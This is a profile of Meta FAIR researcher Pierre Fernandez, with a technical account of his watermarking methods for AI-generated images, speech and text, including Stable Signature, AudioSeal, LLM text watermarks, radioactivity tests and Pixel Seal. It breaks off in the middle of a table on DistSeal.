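# Pierre Fernandez: from a joint Inria and Meta doctorate to watermarking research at FAIR

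## Education, the joint doctorate and the move into watermarking

Pierre Fernandez is a French research scientist in Paris at FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), Meta's AI research laboratory. He works on invisible watermarks, which are signals hidden in an image, a recording or a text that people do not notice but a matching program can detect. He came to the subject through a joint doctorate at Meta and Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Most of his work aims to let people find out whether an AI model made a picture, a voice or a text, and if possible which model.

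In his thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), Fernandez cites an experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which unaided participants told real faces from generated ones with 48.2% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. People use generated material for fraud, impersonation and campaigns to sway opinion. Software that looks for a generator's statistical traces is only partly reliable. One leading detector dropped to chance level when researchers saved the generated images as JPEG files, because all the natural photographs in its training data had been JPEGs. Signed metadata is very hard to forge, but re-uploads and screenshots often strip it, whereas a watermark is embedded in the content itself and stays with it.

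### How a watermark works

A watermarking system has two programs. The embedder takes a piece of content and a message, usually a string of bits, and returns a slightly altered version that looks or sounds the same. The extractor reads the bits back from whatever version is in circulation, which may have been cropped or compressed. The number of bits is the payload. A designer has to balance payload, invisibility and robustness (survival under ordinary processing), because a stronger mark lasts longer and can carry more bits but is easier to notice. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, explains in *Digital watermark* that a mark is easier to hide in content that contains more information, so a high-resolution photo is easier to mark than a short text.

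An extractor returns bits for any image, marked or not, and someone has to decide how many correct bits count as evidence. Fernandez works through a case in his slides for a 2026 computer-vision workshop, *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance* (2026). The hidden message has 100 bits. On a marked image the extractor gets 95 of them right; on a natural image 51 happen to match. He sets the threshold at 80. If each bit read from an unmarked image matches with probability one half, like a coin toss, then the number of matches $S$ among $n$ bits follows a binomial distribution, and

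$$P(S \ge s) = \sum_{i=s}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, \frac{1}{2^{n}}$$

For $n = 100$ and $s = 80$, the formula gives the detector a false positive rate of $5.6 \times 10^{-10}$, or about 6 false alarms in 10 billion unmarked images. If detection requires more than 80 matches, the rate is 1.4 in 10 billion. The same formula gives a p-value for a single image. An unmarked image would have at least 51 matches 46% of the time, and at least 95 about 6 times in $10^{23}$.

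Such low rates are necessary because users upload billions of images to Facebook every day. Fernandez points out that a false positive rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of false detections daily. But the calculated rate depends on the coin-toss assumption, which holds exactly when the operator draws a fresh random message for the test. A platform that checks one fixed message against millions of photographs can get more false alarms than the formula predicts if the extractor's bits favor one value on natural images or are correlated.

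### Studies and the joint doctorate

Fernandez entered École polytechnique, the engineering school in Palaiseau, in 2017, after coming fourth among more than 1,000 candidates in the national entrance examination. He stayed until 2021 and specialised in AI and visual computing. In 2020–2021 he also took the MVA, a master's in mathematics, vision and learning at Paris-Saclay University, and an engineering master's at the École des Ponts, which he leaves out of his CV. In the summer of 2019 he interned at Incepto Medical, a medical-imaging start-up, where he built a tool for viewing the output of deep-learning algorithms. In 2020 and again in late 2021, he interned at the design-software company Dassault Systèmes, working on differentiable physics, which improves a design by computing gradients through a simulator. None of these internships involved watermarking, but his first two papers use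 a technique similar to differentiable physics, with a neural network in place of the simulator and an image in place of the design.

Fernandez came to watermarking through an internship at FAIR. In his thesis acknowledgements, he thanks Alexandre Sablayrolles, then a researcher there, for introducing him to it. He also quotes his future adviser Teddy Furon's greeting to him in 2021, which translates roughly as "So, you want to do watermarking, then?" Research on digital watermarks had grown in the 1990s with the need to protect films and music from copying, then levelled off and declined slightly in the 2010s. Interest revived with generative models. Fernandez later described the field's turn from copyright protection to AI safety in the abstract of a 2025 talk for the *NLP Seminar* at Loria, a computer-science laboratory in Nancy.

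The doctorate was a CIFRE, a French scheme in which a company employs the student, normally for three years, and receives a state subsidy. A public laboratory co-supervises the research, and a university awards the degree. The student gets a salary, use of the company's computers and two sets of colleagues, but rarely spends equal time with both. Fernandez wrote in his thesis that he regretted not spending more time in Rennes. According to Asterès' *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), FAIR's Paris laboratory has hosted more than 120 researchers and doctoral students since it opened in 2015. Of the doctoral students who had finished by the end of 2024, 62% moved elsewhere in French AI. Fernandez finished shortly afterwards and stayed at Meta.

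Furon, in Rennes, brought expertise in watermarking and the theory of detection. He had designed watermarks since at least the 2000s and had studied which detectors are optimal. He belonged to Linkmedia, a team that works on extracting information from large collections of documents and images. IRISA, the Rennes computer-science institute, dates the team to 2014. Furon takes a similar approach to AI models, trying to prove things about them from the outside. The problems he lists in *What is in the black box?* (2024) include how to show that an unknown model is stolen and that a piece of content is AI-generated. He now supervises Enoal Gesny's doctorate on watermarking in another Inria team, ARTISHAU.

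FAIR contributed expertise in image search. Matthijs Douze had worked on video search and spent years at Inria before joining Meta, according to Meta AI's *Matthijs Douze*. Hervé Jégou had also come from Inria. He had invented product quantization, which compresses vectors so that a computer can search very large collections of them, and had founded Faiss, a widely used search library. Jégou left midway through the doctorate. In November 2023 Kyutai (2023), a new non-profit laboratory for open AI research in Paris, presented him as a member of its founding scientific team.

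Fernandez probably began the doctorate itself around the start of 2022. He dates it from 2021 in his CV, but he also lists a position at Dassault from September to December of that year, and in the thesis he counts himself among FAIR's doctoral students of 2022. The 2021 date may well include his FAIR internship. He became a research scientist at Meta in 2024 and defended the thesis on 28 January 2025.

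### Marking images in the feature space of a network

Fernandez's first watermarking paper, *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, appeared in May 2022 at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, with Sablayrolles and all three advisers as co-authors. It drew on both halves of the joint doctorate. Furon had already helped develop a method, published by Vukotić and colleagues, that hides a mark in the features computed by an image-classification network. Fernandez and his co-authors replaced the classifier with a network trained without labels.

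The network, trained with a method named DINO, turns an image into a vector of 2,048 numbers. During training it has to produce matching outputs for different crops and recolourings of the same picture, so its features change little when someone edits an image, as watermarking requires. A classifier, by contrast, can discard information that does not help it assign a class, which leaves its features with less capacity to carry a mark.

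The simplest version only records that a mark is present. The owner picks a secret direction $a$, a vector of length one, in the 2,048-dimensional space. An image counts as marked if its feature vector $x$ lies within a double cone around that direction:

$$|x^{\top}a| > \lVert x\rVert \cos\theta$$

Two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so very few unmarked images fall inside even a wide cone. A false positive rate of one in a million corresponds to an angle $\theta$ of about 84 degrees. The exact rate for a random key is $1 - I_{\cos^2\theta}(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{d-1}{2})$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function. In practice the secret direction stays fixed, so the authors first centre and decorrelate the features to keep natural images from clustering in one part of the space.

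To embed the mark, the program leaves the network alone and changes the pixels. In each of 100 rounds it

1. applies a random edit to the current image, such as a rotation, a crop or a blur;
2. computes the features of the edited image and measures how far they lie from the cone;
3. works back through the network to find which small pixel changes would move them inside.

A perceptual filter shifts the changes towards textured areas, where they are harder to see, and a cap limits the total distortion. The owner can embed a message by replacing the single direction with several perpendicular ones. The sign of the feature vector's component along each one encodes one bit.

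On 118 professional photographs, with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the detector found every mark after a 25-degree rotation. Fernandez and his coauthors reran the older method, which found 27%. After a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, the new detector found 98% of the marks and the older method found 2%. These photographs made detection easier because their high resolution leaves more pixels to carry the mark. On 1,000 more ordinary photographs, Fernandez reports that detection after the same crop fell to 39%. The evidence for learning without labels looks stronger. After JPEG compression, which neither network had seen in training, the detector found 81% of the marks with the self-supervised network and 20% with a classifier of the same architecture. The theoretical false positive rate also held up in testing. At a nominal rate of one in a million, the detector wrongly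 flagged one of the 1.28 million images in ImageNet.

Messages were more fragile than simple marks. With 30 bits per image, JPEG compression flipped about a fifth of the bits, and almost no image kept its whole message. Pictures with little texture were the hardest to mark, which is consistent with CNIL's rule about information. On small images of 128 by 128 pixels, the method beat HiDDeN, a well-known system that trains embedder and extractor together, after JPEG compression (84% of bits correct against 77%). On severe crops it did little better than guessing, while HiDDeN recovered everything. It was also slow, because each image needed its own optimisation, whereas a trained embedder marks an image in a single pass. Partly for that reason, Fernandez's later image and audio systems use trained embedders or extractors.

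### Active Image Indexing

Fernandez wrote the second paper, *Active Image Indexing*, with the same three advisers for the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference. It is about copy detection, the task of recognising a known image when someone uploads an edited version of it. Platforms rely on copy detection so that moderators do not have to review the same harmful picture repeatedly.

A copy-detection system turns every image into a vector and looks for the nearest vector in its database. Comparing a new upload with every entry takes too long at scale, so the index approximates the search. In the main experiment, it divided the space into 4,096 cells and searched only the cell into which the upload fell. It also stored each vector in rounded form using Jégou's product quantization, which cut the vector into eight pieces and replaced each with the nearest of 256 standard pieces. This made search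 500 times faster and the index 256 times smaller, but the system can miss copies. An edit shifts the vector a little, so if the original lay near the border of its cell, the edited copy can fall into a neighboring cell, and the search then doesn't cover the cell that holds the original.

Fernandez and his co-authors moved the original away from the border before its release. Their program computes the image's vector, then adjusts the pixels by gradient descent to bring that vector closer to the rounded version stored in the index. Ten steps are enough and take about 40 milliseconds per image. A model of human vision limits the change at each pixel to what people are unlikely to notice. The index entry does not change, so a platform can treat only some images, or treat images it indexed long ago.

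They tested this on a database of a million images, 10,000 of which they treated and then edited. The table gives the share of edited copies for which the top search result was the right original.

| Edit | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong contrast change | 39% | 96% |
| Strong brightness change | 28% | 92% |
| Blur | 48% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 99% |
| Crop | 14% | 29% |
| Random mix of one to four edits | 13% | 32% |
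| Average over all edits tested | 45% | 75% |

An exhaustive search without shortcuts averaged 99%, so the treatment recovered a little more than half of what the shortcuts had lost. The size of the gain depends on how crude the index is, and the authors chose a crude one to make the effect visible. With a slower and more accurate index, the average rose only from 92% to 94%.

They also compared the method with watermarks that carried a 20-bit serial number, enough to tell a million images apart. The self-supervised watermark from the first paper identified 42% of edited images on average and HiDDeN identified 48%, both well below 75%. I don't think these results show how well watermarking works in general.

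The authors gave the self-supervised watermark only ten optimisation steps and no random edits during embedding, to match the conditions of their own method. A single wrong bit counted as a failure. HiDDeN did better on crops, with 92% against 29%.

Active indexing has a narrower use than a watermark. It works only with the network and index for which the platform prepared the image, it carries no message, and anyone who wants to check an image needs access to the database. It also requires control over images before their release. Fernandez names two kinds of company with that control: large social platforms, and generative AI providers, who decide what leaves their systems. His next paper presented Stable Signature, a method for those providers that builds the watermark into the image generator itself.

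## Doctoral work on marking AI-generated images, speech and text

Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers published its code and weights, came with a separate program that watermarked images after the generator had made them. Anyone who ran the code could switch that program off. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) addresses this weakness of post-hoc watermarking by building the watermark into the generator's own weights, so that a published model marks its images by default. Guillaume Couairon, of Meta and Sorbonne University, worked on it with Fernandez and his three advisers.

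### A signature in the image generator

Stable Diffusion and similar generators, known as latent diffusion models, make a picture in two stages. A diffusion network gradually turns random noise into a compressed version of the picture, the latent, and a second network, the decoder, expands the latent into pixels. Every picture passes through the decoder, so Fernandez and his co-authors retrained only the decoder and not the computationally demanding diffusion network.

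They first needed a program to read the mark. Using HiDDeN's design, they trained an embedder and an extractor together to hide 48 bits in photographs and recover them after cropping, resizing and JPEG compression. Training took about a day on eight graphics processors, and they then discarded the embedder. The bit-matching test assumes that bits read from unmarked images behave like coin tosses, but one of the extractor's bits came out as 1 about 95% of the time. Centring and decorrelating the outputs, as in Fernandez's first watermarking paper, brought the most lopsided bit down to 68%. Fernandez reports in his thesis that this was close enough for the formula to work. On 1.4 million unmarked photographs, the measured false positive rate followed the computed one down to about one in ten million, and was slightly lower than computed at the lowest rates.

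Next, the company picks one 48-bit message, the signature. The training program compresses an ordinary photograph into a latent, has the decoder rebuild it and passes the result to the extractor, whose weights no longer change. It then adjusts the decoder to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{m} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{i}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_m$ measures how far the extracted bits are from the signature, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures the visible difference from the picture the original decoder would have produced. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between robustness and image quality. A hundred training rounds on fewer than 500 photographs are enough, and they take about a minute on one processor. The new decoder has the same structure and speed as the old one but puts the signature into every picture, so people who download the model have no separate watermarking step to turn off.

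Fernandez and his co-authors set the computed false positive rate at one in a billion, which requires a match on at least 44 of the 48 bits. At that rate they detected 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of images after cropping, brightening and JPEG compression combined. The paper's abstract gives more than 90% for the crop to a tenth, but at a looser rate of one in a million. The best detector they knew of that works without a watermark found about half of generated images and wrongly flagged roughly one natural image in a hundred.

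A company can also give each customer a decoder with a different signature. The authors made 1,000 such decoders and added unused signatures to simulate 100,000 customers. They traced 98% of unedited images to the right customer, and 40% after the combined edits. They never traced an image to the wrong customer, because the threshold that keeps false positives rare also rules out close but incorrect matches.

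Image quality hardly changed on the standard measure. HiDDeN, which adds the watermark after generation, was somewhat more robust, recovering 98% of the bits after the combined edits, compared with 92% for Stable Signature. But its computed false positive rate was unreliable without the correction to its outputs.

The method is meant for models whose weights are released, and its main limit is that anyone who downloads the weights can alter the model. When the authors tried to strip the signature from a decoder, they spoiled the pictures, but Fernandez notes in the thesis that Hu and colleagues removed it in 2024 without losing much quality. The signature therefore works mostly against people who make no serious effort to remove it, which is still useful because many users will run a model without changing it.

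Fernandez also calls the method intrusive. A company has to modify every generator it runs and recheck its image quality, whereas one separate embedder can serve them all. For models that stay on a company's servers, he thinks post-hoc watermarking may be better, and he used it for speech.

### Finding a cloned passage in real speech

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez et al., 2024) introduced AudioSeal, which checks for a watermark at every time step, 16,000 times per second of audio. Someone who clones a voice may need to change only a few words of a genuine recording, and a detector that gives one result for the whole file can miss the change and cannot show where it is. Fernandez led the work jointly with Robin San Roman, a fellow doctoral student at FAIR and Inria, and Hady Elsahar, a researcher at FAIR.

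The strongest earlier system, WavMark, hides 32 bits in each second of sound and uses some of them as a fixed pattern that marks where a message starts. Its detector moves along the recording in steps of a twentieth of a second until it finds the pattern. Unmarked audio takes the most computation, because the detector never finds the pattern and has to try every position. This is also the most common case, since most audio people upload to a platform is unmarked.

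AudioSeal has no pattern to search for. Its authors trained a generator, which makes the mark, together with a detector on 4,500 hours of speech. In each training round,

1. the generator takes a one-second clip and produces a faint waveform of the same length, which the program adds to the clip;
2. the program picks random stretches of the marked clip and usually replaces them with the original sound, with silence or with part of another recording;
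3. it applies an edit, such as a filter, an echo or added noise;
4. the detector estimates, for each time step, the probability that the mark is present, and the program corrects both networks according to the errors.

The second step trains the detector to find where a marked passage starts and ends. It also includes plenty of unmarked sound, which the developers of earlier systems had left out of training because they assumed every recording would carry a mark.

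The mark is kept inaudible by auditory masking, in which a louder sound hides a quieter one that occurs at the same moment and in the same frequency range. During training, the program compares the loudness of the mark with that of the speech in each frequency band and short time window, and applies the heaviest penalties where the mark stands out. The generator can also add a 16-bit identifier for the version of the speech model. The detector has separate outputs for the mark and the identifier, so it can detect the mark even when it misreads the identifier.

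The authors compared the two systems on recordings they had not used for training.

| Measure | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on unedited and edited clips | 96% | 85% |
| Overlap between the passage found and the true one, for one marked second in ten (1 is perfect) | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Listeners' quality rating (unmarked recordings scored 80) | 77 | 72 |
| Edited clips traced to the right one of 10,000 model versions | 56% | 54% |

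AudioSeal's detector was 485 times faster than WavMark's on unmarked audio, and its generator added marks 14 times faster. These gains and its more precise localisation make AudioSeal clearly the better choice for a platform that has to scan everything. Its lead in sound quality is less certain because the margins of error overlap. AudioSeal also identified the wrong version more often, in 12% of the clips it detected, compared with 4% for WavMark.

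The accuracy figures need some care because half of the test clips carried a mark and the authors chose the best threshold separately for each edit, which a platform cannot do. The average also hides one bad case for AudioSeal, whose accuracy fell to 61% under a common audio filter while WavMark's stayed at 100%. But WavMark's accuracy dropped to about chance under four of the 14 edits.

A second experiment shows why the researchers preferred a watermark to a classifier that looks for signs of synthesis. The classifier perfectly separated real speech from the output of Voicebox, Meta's speech generator. The researchers then passed the real recordings through a vocoder, the component that turns a speech model's output into sound. This left the words unchanged, but in the hardest case the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%, apparently because it had learned to recognise the vocoder. AudioSeal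 made no errors in the same test.

San Roman and colleagues concluded that a company using AudioSeal can publish its training code and announce that it marks its audio, but should keep the detector's weights confidential, because the mark offers little protection against an attacker who has them. Keeping the weights confidential makes it harder to let the public check recordings independently.

### Marking text through the choice of words

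A program can change a pixel or a sound wave imperceptibly, but it cannot change a word slightly, so watermarks for language models influence which words the model picks as it writes. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) corrects the statistics of the detectors for two existing methods of this kind. Fernandez wrote the paper with Furon and Karim Tit of Inria, and Antoine Chaffin and Vivien Chappelier of the watermarking company Imatag.

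A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $\ell_v$, converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$ and normally draws the next token at random from these probabilities. Both methods make this draw depend on a secret key. The program combines the key with the last few tokens, called the window, and uses the result to start a random number generator. Anyone with the key can regenerate the same random numbers from the text without running the language model.

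Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the random numbers to put a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on a "green list", which changes with every window. The program then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount $\delta$, so that the model draws from

$$q_v = \frac{e^{\ell_v + \delta g_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u + \delta g_u}}, \qquad g_v = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is green} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

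If the green tokens together have a probability of 25%, setting $\delta = 3$ raises it to 87%. The detector counts the green tokens, which on average make up a fraction $\gamma$ of unmarked text and a larger fraction of marked text.

Aaronson and Kirchner use the random numbers differently, in a rule known as Gumbel-max sampling. The program draws a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1 for each token and picks

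$$x = \arg\max_v \; r_v^{1/p_v}$$

For an unlikely token, the exponent $1/p_v$ is large and pushes the result towards zero, so the token is chosen only if its $r_v$ is very close to 1. Averaged over all random numbers, the rule chooses each token with exactly the probability $p_v$ that the model gave it. This is because the rule chooses the token with the smallest $-\ln(r_v)/p_v$, which follows an exponential distribution with rate $p_v$, and among independent exponential variables the chance of being smallest is proportional to the rate. Green lists, by contrast, shift the model's probabilities at every step.

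The detector for this rule looks up the number $r_t$ that belonged to each token of the text and computes

$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1 - r_t)$$

Unmarked text scores 1 per token on average, and marked text scores more. The guaranteed excess is proportional to the text's entropy, which measures how much freedom the model had in choosing its words. As with green lists, a token carries almost no mark when only one continuation is plausible, because the model writes it whatever the random numbers are.

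Under both rules, the mark survives editing better when the window is narrow, because changing a word disturbs every window that contains it. With a strong green-list mark and a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the detector identified 88% of texts whether the window was one token or four. After heavy editing, it identified 58% with the one-token window and 14% with the four-token window. However, narrow windows can make the model repeat itself.

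### Restoring a reliable p-value

To turn a score into a p-value, the developers of both methods had used a Z-test. It compares the average score per token with its expected value $\mu_0$ in unmarked text:

$$Z = \frac{S/T - \mu_0}{\sigma_0/\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation per token. The test then assumes that $Z$ follows a normal distribution. Researchers had checked the resulting false positive rates on only about 500 unmarked texts, which says nothing about rates of one in a million. Fernandez and colleagues ran each detector a million times, on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten different keys. The detectors raised far more false alarms than the test promised.

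Part of the error came from using the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for short texts and very small probabilities. The larger conceptual problem was repetition. The test treats every token as a new coin toss, but the same window always produces the same random numbers. If a three-token sequence occurs 60 times in a formatted list and its last token happens to be green, the detector counts 60 green tokens from a single random draw. One unmarked passage, about a genus of small insects called thrips, contained so many repeated line breaks that it received a p-value of $10^{-21}$, which a teacher or a court would have read as near-certain proof of AI authorship.

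Fernandez and his colleagues replaced the normal approximation with the exact distributions. For green lists, this is the binomial distribution of the bit-matching test, with tokens in place of bits and $\gamma$ in place of one half. For Gumbel-max sampling, the score of unmarked text follows a gamma distribution, and a text of $T$ tokens with score $s$ has the p-value $\Gamma(T,s)/\Gamma(T)$, where $\Gamma(T,s)$ is the upper incomplete gamma function. They also changed the detector to score each combination of window and token only the first time it occurs. With both changes, measured and computed false positive rates agreed even at very low values, except that a detector with no window still produced slightly too many false positives.

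They also tested whether watermarking makes a model worse at question answering, mathematics and programming. Gumbel-max sampling left the average scores of three of Meta's LLaMA language models practically unchanged. Green lists lowered the smallest model's average from 20.5 to about 19 and the largest one's from 32.6 to about 32. The green-list result is limited reassurance because they used a weak setting, $\delta = 1$. In their own detection experiments, they detected at most 2% of texts marked at that strength.

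The third part of the paper extends the marks to identify individual users. Testing a separate key for every user would be slow, so each user gets a shifted copy of the same random numbers, which lets the detector compute all the scores together. In a test with 100,000 simulated users, the method identified the source of about half of the unedited texts, which averaged 149 tokens, at a false positive rate of one in a million.

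### Tracing watermarked text into another model

Developers often train a language model on text from another one, because human-written examples are expensive. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed that the owner of the first model can detect this training if the model's output was watermarked. Tom Sander, of FAIR and École polytechnique, led the work jointly with Fernandez. Sablayrolles and colleagues had coined the term "radioactive" in 2020 for images that leave a detectable trace in any classifier trained on them.

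The obvious test, running the ordinary detector on text the suspect model writes freely, works badly. Every window has its own green list, so a model trained on marked text learns to prefer certain tokens only after the particular windows it saw in training, and these are rare in freely written text.

The program therefore checks where the trace is most likely to be. If the owner has the suspect model's weights, the program feeds it marked text from the first model and checks at each position whether the suspect's prediction for the next token is green. If the owner can only send prompts and read answers, the program scores the answers, but counts only windows that are common in the first model's output. Either way, it scores hundreds of thousands of tokens because the signal is faint.

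False alarms are more likely here than in ordinary detection because the owner's prompts contain marked text, and a model that repeats phrases from its prompt will seem to carry the mark. Without a correction for this, a model that had never seen marked training text got an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ in the prompt-only test. Excluding windows that had already appeared in the prompt raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of such a model.

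For the main experiment, they had Llama-2-chat, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, once with a green-list mark and once without. They mixed the two sets so that 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100% of the pairs carried the mark, and fine-tuned the older Llama-1 on each mixture. The two models were trained on different data, so a shared origin could not explain a match. The mark did not noticeably affect how well the fine-tuned models performed.

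| The owner's knowledge of the training data | With the suspect model's weights | With its answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Has the marked texts used in training | $p < 10^{-30}$ at 1% marked | $p < 10^{-10}$ at 1% marked |
| Has none of them | $p < 10^{-5}$ at 5% marked | $p < 10^{-5}$ at about 10% marked |

The bottom row is the realistic case, since a developer who copies another model's output is unlikely to hand over the training data. Earlier methods for detecting whether a model has seen a text do not work here because they need the text itself. The prompt-only test took about 10,000 queries, which a company can afford.

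The trace is weaker when the watermark uses a wider token window. In a prompt-only test on models trained entirely on marked text, the average p-value was about $10^{-44}$ with a one-token window, $10^{-10}$ with two tokens and 0.04 with four. A company that chooses a wide window to protect the quality of its text therefore loses most of its ability to trace the text this way. The owner also has to guess roughly what the suspect model learned from. When a model had been trained on English text, the signal was much weaker in tests in other languages. Later training on other data also weakened the signal, but it was still detectable.

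All these experiments concern fine-tuning, in which a few million tokens can shape a model's behaviour. They do not show how strong the trace would be after pretraining on far more data. A low p-value also does not prove that a developer copied on purpose, because, as Sander and colleagues point out, the people developers pay to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT.

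## Research scientist at Meta: the team, its tools and their use

Fernandez started Meta's watermarking research as a doctoral student. He reports in his CV that after joining the staff in 2024 he helped create a team that grew from zero to eight people in a year, and he calls himself the "primary contributor" to Meta's watermarking research and production work. The team's papers are consistent with this, since he is an author of all the main ones, though colleagues often lead or share the lead. He also reports more than 9,800 citations by January 2026. Only about 400 are for Stable Signature, his most cited watermarking paper. Most of the rest are probably for DINOv2, a widely used image-recognition network that he helped evaluate during his doctorate.

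His newest paper, from May 2026, lists his affiliation as FAIR within Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. He also spoke for FAIR at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2026.

Several of his colleagues had worked with him before. Hady Elsahar and Tuan Tran had co-written the AudioSeal paper, and Tom Sander had led the radioactivity study with him. Tomáš Souček shared the lead on Pixel Seal, a watermark for images and video. Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, who also co-wrote Google's paper on its image watermark, led DistSeal, which builds marks into image generators. Hongyan Chang was a core contributor to TextSeal, a watermark for language models. Valeriu Lacatusu and Alexandre Mourachko contributed to Pixel Seal, DistSeal and TextSeal. Fernandez also mentored an intern, apparently Nikola Jovanović of ETH Zurich, with whom he published a watermark for generators that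 build images token by token.

Meta distributes these tools, along with AudioSeal and Stable Signature, in an open-source collection called Meta Seal. The models are released under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. The collection also includes Watermark Anything, which can put separate marks on different parts of an image, and Sync Seal, which helps a detector undo geometric edits. Another tool, WMForger, forges watermarks so that researchers can test how well a system resists forgery.

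### Pixel Seal

Meta released Video Seal, the forerunner of Pixel Seal, as open source in December 2024. The Express Tribune's *Meta unveils tool to watermark AI-generated videos* (2024) reports that Meta re-released Watermark Anything and AudioSeal under a permissive licence at the same time. To save computation, Video Seal calculates a mark only once every few frames and copies it to the frames in between. This can leave ghost images when the picture moves, and the marks sometimes show as blobs in flat areas such as the sky.

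Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Pixel Seal* (December 2025), trace much of the visibility problem to the way developers train watermarks. The training program needs a number for how visible a mark is, and the usual choices are poor substitutes for human eyes. Mean squared error, for example, treats a change in a clear sky like an equal change in foliage, although people notice the first far more easily. Pixel Seal replaces these measures with a discriminator, a third network that learns during training to tell marked images from unmarked ones. The program adjusts the embedder and extractor to reduce

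$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{msg}} - \lambda\, D(\hat{x}_w), \qquad \hat{x}_w = x + \beta\,(x_w - x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{msg}}$ measures the errors in the extracted bits after a simulated edit, and $D$ is the discriminator's score, which is higher for images that look unmarked. The factor $\beta$ scales the difference between the original $x$ and the marked image $x_w$ before the discriminator sees it. Values above 1 therefore lead to fainter marks, and values below 1 to more robust ones. The released model uses $\beta = 1$.

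An embedder could satisfy the discriminator by adding no mark. The team therefore trains first with a strong, visible mark and no discriminator. Once the extractor reads the bits reliably, they add the discriminator and gradually reduce the mark to a fifth of its initial strength. When they started with a weaker mark or used the discriminator from the beginning, the networks learned nothing and the extractor got half the bits right, as it would by guessing.

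They also changed how training handles large pictures. The embedder works at 256 by 256 pixels, so when marking a larger picture, the program shrinks it, computes the mark and enlarges the mark to fit the original. Earlier systems skipped this enlargement in training, so their extractors weren't trained on its effects. Pixel Seal includes the whole procedure in training.

This second change seems to have improved robustness the most. With training at the fixed small size, the share of correct bits after a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression fell from 94% to 68%. Adding back a small mean-squared-error penalty made little difference, but a penalty ten times larger prevented the networks from learning. So relying on the discriminator alone may help mainly by reducing the need for tuning.

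256-bit Pixel Seal was compared with other systems on 1,000 images from Meta's own generator. The last column gives an estimate of how noticeable the mark is, on a scale where three quarters of viewers would see a difference of 1.

| System | Payload | Bits correct after geometric edits | After crop, brightness change and JPEG | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 256 bits | 95% | 91% | 0.34 |
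| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 83% | 69% | 0.45 |
| InvisMark | 94 bits | 77% | 94% | 0.26 |
| TrustMark-P | 100 bits | 65% | 52% | 0.19 |

Pixel Seal is the only one of these that carries a long message and withstands both kinds of edit, though it is not the least visible. Its advantage is smaller on video. After video compression alone, it recovered 86% of the bits in clips from Meta's video generator, against 89% for Video Seal. With a crop and a brightness change added, it recovered 70% against 63%. Even 70% of 256 bits is strong evidence of a watermark, since by the coin-toss formula an unmarked video has about one chance in ten billion of matching that many.

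### An outside comparison

In October 2026, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni of Original Pictures Technologies, a provenance company, tested openly available watermarks from 12 methods under one protocol. Their paper, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), ranked them by a score that equally weights quality, robustness to common compression, speed and cost. Pixel Seal came first for images and video, and AudioSeal for audio.

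For images, Pixel Seal did best at a strength slightly below its default. After JPEG compression, the extractor read 98.8% of the bits correctly, and all 85 test images passed a check against the expected message with a computed false positive rate below one in a million. But all 256 bits were correct in only 32% of the images. At that strength, the mark works for confirming a known message but is less suitable for reading an unknown serial number unless the operator adds error correction.

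When the testers kept only the central quarter of each picture, Pixel Seal retained 83% of its bits and Watermark Anything 96%, while Video Seal and TrustMark did no better than chance.

The video result is based on six short clips. At its default strength, Pixel Seal missed the required 95% on one clip by 0.1 percentage points, so the winning version used a watermark twice as strong. This lowered the video quality score from 95.5 to 86.0 out of 100.

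AudioSeal scored higher than WavMark on speech quality (4.44 against 4.15) and added its mark nearly seven times faster, although WavMark recovered slightly more bits. AudioSeal raised no false alarms on 46 unmarked recordings, but with so few, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7.7%. Its 16-bit message is too short to establish that rate by calculation, because even a complete match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

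Kazempourradi and colleagues excluded models without an open licence from the ranking, including SilentCipher, which had the best audio quality. They also tested watermarks only against routine processing, so first place is not evidence that a watermark resists deliberate removal.

### DistSeal

Like any post-hoc watermark, Pixel Seal is easy to switch off in an open model. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues introduced DistSeal in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026). DistSeal can build the watermark into the decoder, as Stable Signature does, or into the network that produces the latent.

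They first train a separate embedder that changes the latent $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$z_w = z + \epsilon\, W(z, m)$$

Here $m$ is a 64-bit message, $W$ is the embedder and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. The ordinary decoder turns $z_w$ into a picture, and an extractor learns to read the message from edited versions of that picture. The second stage, distillation, removes the need for the embedder. The team fixes one message and continues training the generator on marked latents until the generator produces them itself. Alternatively, they train the decoder to turn unmarked latents into marked pictures.

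The table shows results for a diffusion model. FID measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The unmarked model scores 10.66.

| Where the program adds the mark | Average bits correct | After combined edits | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
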